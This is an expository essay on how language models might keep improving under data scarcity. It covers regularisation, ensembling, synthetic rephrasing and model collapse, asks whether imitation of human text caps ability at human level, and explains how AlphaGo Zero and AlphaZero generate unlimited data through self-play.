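Another way to use more compute is *ensembling*, which means training several networks of the same design on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each network starts from different random numbers and is trained on the text in a different order. This helps because several clues may each predict the next token fairly well, but a single network tends to rely on just one. Networks trained separately may rely on different clues, so their average uses more of them.

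Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks had a lower loss than they estimated for a single network of unlimited size. They then estimated the loss an ensemble would approach as both the number and the size of its networks grew without limit. To convert these losses into amounts of text, they estimated how much more data the standard recipe would need to match each result.

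| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Saving in data at that limit | Saving by the best models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | none | none |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The last column is more reliable because it needs no extrapolation in model size or number of networks. The estimated savings were similar for every amount of text the team tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens. Users also don't have to run a whole ensemble, because developers can use *distillation*, which means training one network on text that other networks have produced. The team used it to compress eight 300-million-parameter networks into one while keeping 83 per cent of the gain.

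The team reports a much larger reduction in data for mathematics. They continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for a model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But they had improved the settings for the smaller collection, while the model trained on the full collection used settings from an earlier paper, so a like-for-like comparison would probably give a smaller factor.

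### Disagreements in the 2026 experiments

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds another form of regularisation. The researchers trained their models on each passage twice, once intact and once with randomly chosen tokens hidden, and the models had to predict the next token both times. Hiding tokens makes it harder for a model to recognise a memorised passage from its exact wording. When added to strong weight decay, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens. It also lowered the loss on a collection of mostly code, although the team had tuned the method's settings only on general web text.

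Xu and colleagues cast doubt on other researchers' finding that diffusion models, which predict many hidden tokens together, beat ordinary next-token models when text is scarce. They reproduced that result with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the next-token model's was 3.42, which suggests that most of the apparent advantage came from regularising the next-token model too weakly.

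They also question the Chinchilla formula's separate penalties for model size and data, which imply that having 400 million tokens instead of 100 million lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. In their runs, larger models gained more. They propose a formula in which the two penalties are combined:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

When they fitted several formulas to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the runs with 400 million, this formula had a typical error of 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for both the Chinchilla formula and the 2023 repetition formula. It also fitted the earlier runs by Kim and colleagues best. But it should not be extrapolated far beyond the range of the experiments, because its fitted value of E is 0.306. That would mean a perfect predictor chooses among only about 1.4 equally likely tokens, and human text is hardly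 that predictable. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives about six tokens.

Whether extra compute eventually does harm is also in dispute. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, examined a recent formula by Lovelace and colleagues which adds a penalty for overfitting. For 100 million tokens, it predicts that loss is lowest at roughly 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and then rises as a developer spends more. Baron and colleagues blame this largely on the practice of keeping weight decay fixed while models grow. From trial runs at many sizes they derived a rule for adjusting it:

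weight decay ∝ N^0.40 × R^0.66 / U^0.87

In this rule, R counts all passes, including the first. Weight decay rises to about 1.6 times its previous value when the number of passes doubles, and falls to a little over half when the amount of text doubles. With this rule and ensembling, the loss fell below 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP, while the older recipe got no lower than 3.35. A loss of 3.35 is equivalent to guessing among about 28.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.20 to guessing among about 24.5.

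Even with better weight decay, the loss drifted above the predicted values as compute grew and eventually began to rise again. Adding ensembling kept it falling at every compute budget tested. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout and no ensembles, so the limit they found on useful compute may apply to their recipe rather than to the text.

### The price in compute

Saving data this way takes far more compute. The best ensemble in *Pre-training under infinite compute* took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP to train, about 10,000 times as much as a compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens. This estimate uses the usual six operations per parameter per token and assumes that each model in the ensemble made 16 passes over the data.

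By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, a second network becomes a better use of compute than a larger network or more passes at about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 100 million tokens, that threshold is roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP. For 100 trillion tokens, a millionfold extrapolation that nobody has tested, it would be about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly 2,000 times what a compute-optimal run on the same text would take. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite, developers would cross that threshold five or six years after text became scarce. Until then they would have only repetition, larger networks and better regularisation, which would ease a shortage of text but not prevent it.

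### Having a model rewrite the text

Developers can also use compute to produce new text. In *rephrasing*, they have an existing model rewrite a web page in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. Alternatively, they can give the model only a topic or a few keywords and have it write a textbook chapter.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rephrased web pages with synthetic textbooks in over 1,000 training runs at Meta, using models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text. Training on rephrased pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web pages, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. Mixtures of synthetic and web text did much better. At the larger data budgets, models trained on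 one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss with one-fifth to one-tenth as many tokens as models trained on web text alone.

That factor overstates the saving in human text because it counts the tokens a model trains on but not the web pages used for the rephrasing. The web text in the comparison was also unfiltered, so part of the benefit may have come from turning messy pages into clean prose. A developer can get some of that benefit by discarding bad pages.

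In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of what rephrasing can do for a fixed stock of text. They again started with 200 million tokens of web text, and trained models with 300 million parameters. Llama 3.1, a separate model with 8 billion parameters, rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. This lowered the loss on unseen web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much original text. The improvement seemed to level off at about 32 versions of each document.

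Each synthetic token was worth roughly a fortieth of a new human one. The average original had 1,243 tokens and the average rewrite 708, so 32 rewrites came to 18 times the length of the original, but they were worth only as much as new human text 0.48 times its length.

Placing all the versions of a document one after another, with the original last, raised the saving to 1.64 times. The best method cut each document into pieces and had the 8-billion-parameter model write, before each piece, a short train of thought leading to it from the earlier text. This had the same effect as 1.80 times as much text and improved average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests by 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for simple rephrasing.

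The best share of synthetic text depends on what other text is available. Kang and colleagues at Meta found that about 30 per cent was best for rephrased pages, and under 5 per cent for synthetic textbooks in their smaller runs. In the 2026 experiments, the best mixtures drew 75 to 90 per cent of the training text from a stream consisting mostly of rewrites. The results probably differ because the Meta models could train on new web pages instead of synthetic text, while the models in the 2026 experiments could only repeat the same 200 million tokens.

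These results may not show that compute can replace text, because Llama 3.1 had learned from far more than 200 million tokens and its rewrites may have carried some of that knowledge to the smaller model. If a developer has already used all the text in the world, no outside model has read more. A model trained only on one collection of text cannot add facts to it by rewriting it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think most of the gain would survive. When they made the student five times larger, and so closer in ability to the model doing the rewriting, it gained more from the synthetic text. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 improved at factual questions by training on its own rephrasings. This is possible because a model does not learn everything from a passage the first time, and may learn a fact more easily after seeing it in several wordings. In the Meta study,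 rewrites by a model with 70 billion parameters were no more useful than those by one with 8 billion, which is some evidence that the benefit does not come mainly from the rewriter's superior knowledge. But a direct test would train the rewriting model on the same limited text as the student, and none of these experiments did that.

### Model collapse

Training on model-written text also risks *model collapse*. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration, published in Nature, in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on text from earlier models, and the errors accumulated until the output degenerated. The collapse begins with the rare words, facts and styles in the *tails* of the distribution.

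To see why, suppose that one sentence in a collection of 1,000 contains the word "quixotic". A model learns the frequency of every word perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, which become the only training text for the next model. On average, one of the new sentences will contain "quixotic", but there is a 37 per cent chance that none will (0.999^1000). In that case, the word is missing from the next model's training text, and no later model can recover it. After ten generations, about 84 per cent of the words that started out this rare will have disappeared, while a word found in 100 of the original sentences is almost certain to survive. This matters a good deal for depth in writing, because outstanding prose is also rare.

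The example depends on each generation's text replacing the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reported that models avoid collapse if the synthetic text is added to the human text instead. The original 1,000 sentences would then stay in the collection, so "quixotic" could not vanish. Each new batch would also be a smaller share of the collection (a half, then a third, then a quarter), so it would change the word frequencies less. All the new batches together would add less than two-thirds of the squared error that comes from replacing the original text once.

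This assumes that developers can tell which text is human. They have copies of the web from before language models were common, but newer pages mix human and model-written text. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that models progressively lose quality or diversity when they train on their own output without enough fresh real data in each generation.

Large pretraining experiments have not confirmed the more alarming predictions about synthetic text. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier researchers had seen collapse in a small model when as little as 1 per cent of its training text was synthetic. The Meta team found no such damage from rephrased text, though their results for synthetic textbooks did resemble collapse. They tested only one generation, so their experiments could not show whether errors build up over many generations.

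A network can even learn from the output of another network just like it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 300-million-parameter model wrote text without any prompt, and a new network of the same design trained on this text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The new network beat the best ordinary model of its size and roughly matched the limit of 3.43 for single networks. The researchers think the second network combines what it finds in the text with what the first one found, so it works like an ensemble of two. Their later experiments fit this explanation. Combining many networks trained this way brought no further gain, whereas rephrased text lowered the limit for ensembles by at least 0.12. Training on the model's own output was therefore a more efficient way to extract what the original text already contained.

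### Lower loss and better writing

Nearly all these experiments are tiny by current standards. Apart from the 2023 work on repetition and the Meta study, few trained models with more than 2 billion parameters or used more than a billion or two distinct tokens. If the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, as Dwarkesh Patel estimates, they are over 3,000 times larger than the largest model in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The savings might hold at that scale, but researchers have checked them only over an eightfold range in the amount of text.

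Two hundred million tokens is also Patel's estimate of what a person has heard and read by adulthood. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on half that amount, and it answered 55 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in a reading test correctly, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Hiding tokens had raised its score from 45 per cent. Nobody has shown that the savings from ensembling and rewriting multiply together. Even if the largest of them did, they would be worth about nine times as much text, while the gap Patel estimates between models and people is at least 50,000 times.

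These methods weaken the supply version of the forecast, because they show that a fixed stock of text contains more than one pass of training can extract. They provide much less evidence about the ceiling version, because the researchers calculated how much human text each method saves by measuring how well a model predicts other human text. Xu and colleagues looked at which predictions improved most when they hid tokens during training. Of the top 0.1 per cent, 63 per cent were continuations of words or names, 16 per cent were in foreign or transliterated text, and 12 per cent were punctuation marks. A model that gets these right is better at reading messy web pages, but this does not show that it could write better than the people who wrote them.

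## Does learning from human work stop at human level?

A model that predicts human text perfectly also predicts the errors in it. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who write about a medicine get the dose wrong. The model's loss is lowest when it gives the wrong dose a probability of 30 per cent, so its sampled answers will give the wrong dose 30 per cent of the time. A bigger network would only bring the error rate closer to 30 per cent.

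Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this argument. They imagine k experts who write the training examples, each equally likely to answer any question. The model with the lowest loss is the average of the experts:

f̂(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / k

Suppose a model imitates a group of experts, so that its probability of giving any answer to a question is the average of theirs. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. If three experts are right 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, the model is right 60 per cent of the time.

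The proof assumes that users sample answers in exact proportion to the model's probabilities and that every expert writes equally often about every subject, but neither has to be true in practice.

### Two informal versions

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, wrote that a language model has to predict the current writer's likely mistakes and then make them "right on cue". If a model makes a mistake on a mathematics test, the best continuation may be to repeat it throughout, because a real student who had made it once probably would.

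In the post's argument, training also fixes a model's worst weaknesses first, because raising the probability of the right token from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the loss as much as raising it from 50 to 100 per cent, so extra capacity makes a model passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. nostalgebraist expected that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, but no longer endorsed all of the draft when publishing it, and noted early results in which some skills appeared abruptly at about 100 billion parameters. Later models did far more than nostalgebraist had expected, but they were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't settle what imitation alone can do.

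Dearnaley (2023) argues in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively) that a language model can extrapolate only a little beyond the smartest people whose writing it learns from. However large the model, its training text contains nothing by anyone with an IQ over 200, so it has no examples of such a mind to imitate. It can easily guess that a smarter writer would solve the same problems faster and more reliably. But a smarter writer would also solve some problems that nobody else could, which is hard to imagine without having seen it done. Dearnaley guesses that extrapolation from human text might reach an IQ of 240 at most.

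To go further, models at that level would have to write a new internet for their successors to learn from. He estimates that this would need 2.4 times as much text as the old one, with each token taking 2.4 times as much compute to write, so the total would be about 5.8 times the compute a model at IQ 100 would need to write an internet. Each further step would take even more compute. The numbers are only illustrative because IQ ranks people against one another, and a score of 240 doesn't mean 2.4 times as much of anything. The general point, that imitating something better requires examples of something better, doesn't depend on them. In a postscript, he exempts mathematics and perhaps coding, where a computer can check the results.

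### Which human does the model imitate?

If a model reproduces a writer's mistakes when cued to, it may well have the knowledge to avoid them. nostalgebraist also drew this conclusion and thought a model's abilities are much greater than prompting shows.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a network trained to predict human chess players' moves, including their blunders. Users can set the rating of the player it imitates, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. So even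 when Maia-2 played like a beginner and ignored a threat, its internal activity still contained information about that threat.

The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a move and holds 8.2 per cent of the parameters. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. But they had chosen positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest setting, so the experiment shows only that retraining recovered the skill of the strongest players the model had learned from.

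A developer can similarly prompt or fine-tune a language model to write like the best contributors. Average human work is therefore a poor estimate of the ceiling, even for pure imitation, and the best human work is a more plausible one.

### Averaging out mistakes

If eleven judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 judges, the figure is about 98 per cent. Each judge is still right only 60 per cent of the time, but their mistakes fall on different questions, so those who are wrong are usually outvoted.

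Majority voting does not cancel errors that all the judges share. If a popular misconception makes every judge wrong on a fifth of the questions, the majority can't be right on more than 80 per cent of them, however many judges vote.

Users can get a similar vote from a language model by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choices. At temperature τ, the program raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, it uses the learned probabilities unchanged. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely option. If 40 per cent of players find the right move in a chess position and 30 per cent choose each of two blunders, a model that has learned these probabilities plays the right move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 47 per cent at 0.5 and 90 per cent at 0.1. At temperatures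 near zero, the model can therefore almost always play the right move even when most players get it wrong, as long as the right move is more common than any single wrong one.

The model still learns the average of its experts, but the proof doesn't apply in this case because the user no longer samples from that average.

### Chess players who beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tried this with chess games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained separate networks of 50 million parameters on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network learned to predict the next character in the text of a game, without being given the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, the team had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three of its weaker levels. A network that failed to produce a legal move in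 five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games with player ratings capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, though the team elsewhere puts the first nearer 1450. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93 per cent, so the first network was much stronger than anyone whose games it had learned from. At temperature 1, neither network beat its cap.

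The advantage came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-capped network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. That fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

The network trained on games capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Better players make fewer random slips, so more of their remaining mistakes are ones they share. In about 3,000 common positions, the team found that players' moves varied less as the cap rose. This evidence is limited, because there were only three caps and most middle-game positions occur too rarely to measure. The network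 itself may also have been a limit, since a small model that isn't given the board position might not play much above 1500 whatever games it is trained on.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, applied the idea to language. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs of facts about it. In one experiment, each expert had only 20 per cent of the facts right and replaced each of the others with a random error. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero. Only about 20 of the experts had any given fact right, but the other 80 made many different errors, so the true answer was usually still the most common one.

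Real writers' errors are much less scattered than that, because writers read the same textbooks and repeat the same myths. Voting also needs answers that can match. Two programmers may agree on what a function should return, but two novelists asked for a story will never write the same one, and picking the most likely word each time tends to produce the phrase most writers would have used. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

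### Combining what different people know

People write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 50 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On an even mixture of questions, each gets 70 per cent. If nine-tenths of the text on each subject comes from the specialist, a model that copies the text faithfully gets 86 per cent and beats both experts, even at temperature 1. The proof doesn't apply here because the experts don't write equally often about everything.

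In an experiment by Abreu and colleagues, set in a fictional world, each expert had only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts right, and the experts' errors did not have to be independent. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects. The method fails when most of the writing on a subject comes from the people who know least about it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives the example of astrology, where a model will tend to answer like an astrologer.

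This is mainly a gain in breadth. The model beats the lawyer and the cryptographer overall, but it is still slightly worse than the lawyer on a legal question. Cunningham similarly distinguishes beating the best individual on average from beating the best person on each question. He thinks imitation can easily achieve the first by reducing noise and combining expertise. The second is harder, and achieving it would come closer to contradicting the forecast about depth.

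A model can outperform the experts it learns from by combining facts that no single expert knows. If one expert knows where a woman was born and another knows who is mayor of that town, neither alone can name the mayor of her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert did know. It correctly answered 34 per cent of the two-step questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing rules. More varied wordings of the facts raised this to 37 per cent. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them.

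### Predicting what people observed

Human text also records things that its authors did not understand. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. Its companion page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used the records to discover that the orbits are ellipses. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's tables would reach a lower loss by learning the orbits than by learning only Brahe's theory of them, because the planets' actual motion determined the numbers.

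A perfect learner would match human text of this kind, so the first step of the ceiling argument is correct. But the learner would have to know more than the author to do this, so it doesn't follow that learning from human text stops at human level.

Getting the knowledge out could require careful prompting. Cunningham compares asking such a model where Venus will be on 16 June with having it complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The question prompts the model to predict what a person would answer, errors included, whereas the sentence prompts it to predict what a person would see. In 2023 he knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way. The nearest precedent he offers is research from the 1950s onwards in which simple statistical formulas, using a handful of cues, made better clinical judgements than experts.

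nostalgebraist accepts that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities, but asks how much compute it takes to get there. Most of the interesting abilities might lie in the last tiny fraction of the loss. If reaching them took a hundred further tenfold increases in compute, the principle would be true and of no practical use.

The argument is also stronger for code than for fiction. When a web page shows a program followed by its output, a computer produced the output, and a model can predict it reliably only by working out what the program does. In a short story, nearly every word depends on the author's choice rather than on an outside fact.

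### Taking longer than the author did

Dearnaley accepts that a large model would be superhuman in speed. Groups of people write Wikipedia articles and scientific papers slowly, with many rounds of editing and debate. A model that predicts the finished text could learn to write as well as those groups, but no better, in a single pass.

A model can also spend longer on a problem than the author did. In the experiment with two-step questions, Abreu and colleagues let the model write out the intermediate fact (the birthplace) before answering with the mayor, and its accuracy rose to over 60 per cent. The model needed only more steps to use the facts it already had.

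Another way to spend more compute is to sample many answers and take the most common one. This has the same limit as lowering the temperature. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Doing better requires a way to recognise the right answer even when it isn't the most common one.

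### Why imitation levels off and self-play need not

These methods let imitation exceed the typical contributor, and sometimes every contributor, but the gain from averaging is limited. Once the temperature is near zero, lowering it further brings no improvement. Training a second chess network on the first one's games would not help much either, because those games would contain little variety and the second network would learn to repeat any blunder the first always makes.

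In self-play, the result of each game provides information that was not in the earlier games. The program becomes less likely to play a move that keeps losing, even if every human player favours it, and its opponent improves as it does. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go without any human games, is the best-known example.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) combined the two kinds of training. They started with a chess network from the open project Leela Chess Zero. The network had learned by imitating a program that searches through many possible continuations before it moves, and it plays at up to human master strength without searching. Imitation therefore limits a network to human level only when its teacher is human.

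About 2,000 steps of self-play training then raised its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and on checkmates in four moves from 77 to 81 per cent. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. In the newly solved puzzles, the network had already ranked the winning move second or third. The extra training solved none of the puzzles where the network had originally given the solution a probability below about 5 per cent. Reinforcement learning can reward only the moves that a program tries, and a program that has learned by imitation rarely tries moves its teacher would not have played. Miłosz and colleagues had also kept the network close to its original choices, because without that constraint it ended up playing the same opening line repeatedly. A short run of self-play after imitation can thus leave many of the imitator's limits in place, even in chess,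 where the rules give a clear result for every game.

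## Why do games supply unlimited training data?

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing itself, without human games to imitate. DeepMind started its network with random parameters, so its first moves were random. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles.

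### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points on the board and a pass). It also outputs a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move, where −1 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win.

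Before each move, the program runs a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 short simulations. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total of N across all the moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value goes into the averages for the moves that led there.

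Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B only 10 per cent. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.1, and B 5 times with an average value of 0.4. If c is 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and B scores 0.4 + 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.57. The search therefore tries B next, although the network gave A a higher probability. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, the search has raised B's probability from 10 to 75 per cent.

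The program picks a move according to these new probabilities and repeats the search for the other side. When the game ends, the scoring rules determine the winner. For each position, the program stores the search's probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p stands for the network's own move probabilities and the sum runs over all moves. The first part makes the network better at predicting who will win, and the second pulls its probabilities towards the search's. (There is also a small weight-decay penalty.) The next search starts from this improved network, so it finds better moves still.

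A program can learn only from moves it tries, which was the problem with the short run of chess self-play after imitation. To make AlphaGo Zero try more moves, its team mixed random noise into the network's initial move probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program also picked moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited one.

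### Four conditions for self-play

The cycle depends on four things:

1. a cheap and exact simulator
2. an exact verifier
3. a way to produce better play than the network's own
4. an opponent of similar strength

The rules of Go provide the simulator, because a computer can use them to work out the exact position after any move. The program does this constantly, both in its search and in the actual game.

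Games also provide the verifier, but the researchers had to choose the scoring rules carefully. The rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries between their territories, and a program that plays at random often leaves such positions. For training, the researchers used a different scoring system that a computer can apply to any position.

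AlphaGo Zero played better with tree search than without it. The final version had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. The same network without search had a rating of 3,055. That was still close to the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, which did use search. Through training, the network had thus learned much of what the search found.

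The opponent has to be about as strong as the program, because a program learns very little from a one-sided game. If a beginner loses 99 games out of 100 to a champion, each result carries only about 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the players are evenly matched. A program that plays a copy of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. In AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far played itself to produce the training games, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match against it.

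### Starting with and without human games

The original AlphaGo started by imitating people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network was trained to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. The network predicted 57 per cent of the moves correctly. Without search, it had a rating of 1,517, far below Fan Hui's 2,908.

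The network then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This method is crude because it penalises even the good moves in a lost game. Still, after a day the new network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the imitation network.

AlphaGo also needed a second network to judge who was winning, and there were too few human games to train it well. The games contained millions of positions but only 160,000 results, and successive positions in a game differ by a single stone, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on others. The team solved this shortage of data with compute, generating 30 million games of self-play and training the network on one position from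 each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on others.

| | AlphaGo, 2015 match version | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human positions | 29.4 million | none | none |
| Self-play games | about 31 million | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training time | about a month in three stages | 3 days | 40 days |
| Match result | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

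AlphaGo played about six times as many games against itself as AlphaGo Zero did in its first three days of training. But AlphaGo chose each move in those games with a single pass through its network, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. The number of games therefore can't explain why AlphaGo Zero was stronger, and the quality of play probably mattered more.

To compare self-play with imitation, the AlphaGo Zero team trained a network of the same design on the human games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. Although it was now the weaker player, the human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves better, getting 54.3 per cent right, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network after three days.

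AlphaGo Master, which lost 89–11 to the 40-day version, used the same learning method but began with human games. It had won all 60 of its games against top professionals, so starting from human play had not kept it at human level. The human games may not explain its lower rating (4,858), because Master also used hand-designed features.

### Did progress slow at human level?

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout its training. It passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol four games to one, after 36 hours and kept improving. A version trained for 40 days ended up about 1,450 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Any slowdown at human level was too small to prevent the program from quickly becoming much stronger than human players.

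AlphaZero extended the method to chess and *shogi*, or Japanese chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero trained for about nine hours in chess and first outperformed the champion program, Stockfish, after four. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the finished program won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. After 12 hours of training in shogi, it won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the champion shogi program.

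AlphaGo Zero made eight training examples out of every Go position by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero did not use this trick because it doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forwards. After 13 days of training in Go, AlphaZero still won 61 per cent of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so losing the extra examples was not a serious handicap.

Silver and colleagues note that chess programs also improved steadily before self-play took over, in the two decades after Deep Blue defeated the human world champion in 1997, even though people wrote the programs' rules for judging positions. Those programs had an exact simulator and could search millions of positions per second, and this was enough to make them far stronger than the experts who had advised them.

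In the training of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the legal moves, the search and the final score do not depend on how well people play, so there is no obvious reason for progress to slow at the level of a human champion.

### What the games cost

"Unlimited" data still takes compute to produce. A typical game of Go lasts about 150 moves, and AlphaGo Zero searched for 0.4 seconds before each one. At that rate, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take over nine years. To fit them into three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,100 games at once. For AlphaZero, it used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and only 16 second-generation chips to train the network on them. Although the newer chips were more powerful, most of the hardware clearly went to generating data.

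Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much additional compute improves performance. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex is convenient because enlarging the board makes the game harder, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

With very little compute, the networks played at random. Past a certain point their best ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until they reached perfect play. The slope was the same on every board:

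rating ≈ a + 500 × log₁₀(compute)

A player with ten times its opponent's training compute should win about 95 per cent of their games, and one with twice as much should win about two-thirds. Jones notes that the second figure matches a simple lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. He suggests that networks might similarly accumulate strategies in proportion to their compute, though he admits the match could be a coincidence.

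This is the logarithmic rule from Barak's account of AI progress, with b constant at 500 rating points until the player is close to perfect. The Hex players are compute-limited by the definition used for language models, because a developer with more compute can always generate more games to train on. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results by Neumann and Gros for the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

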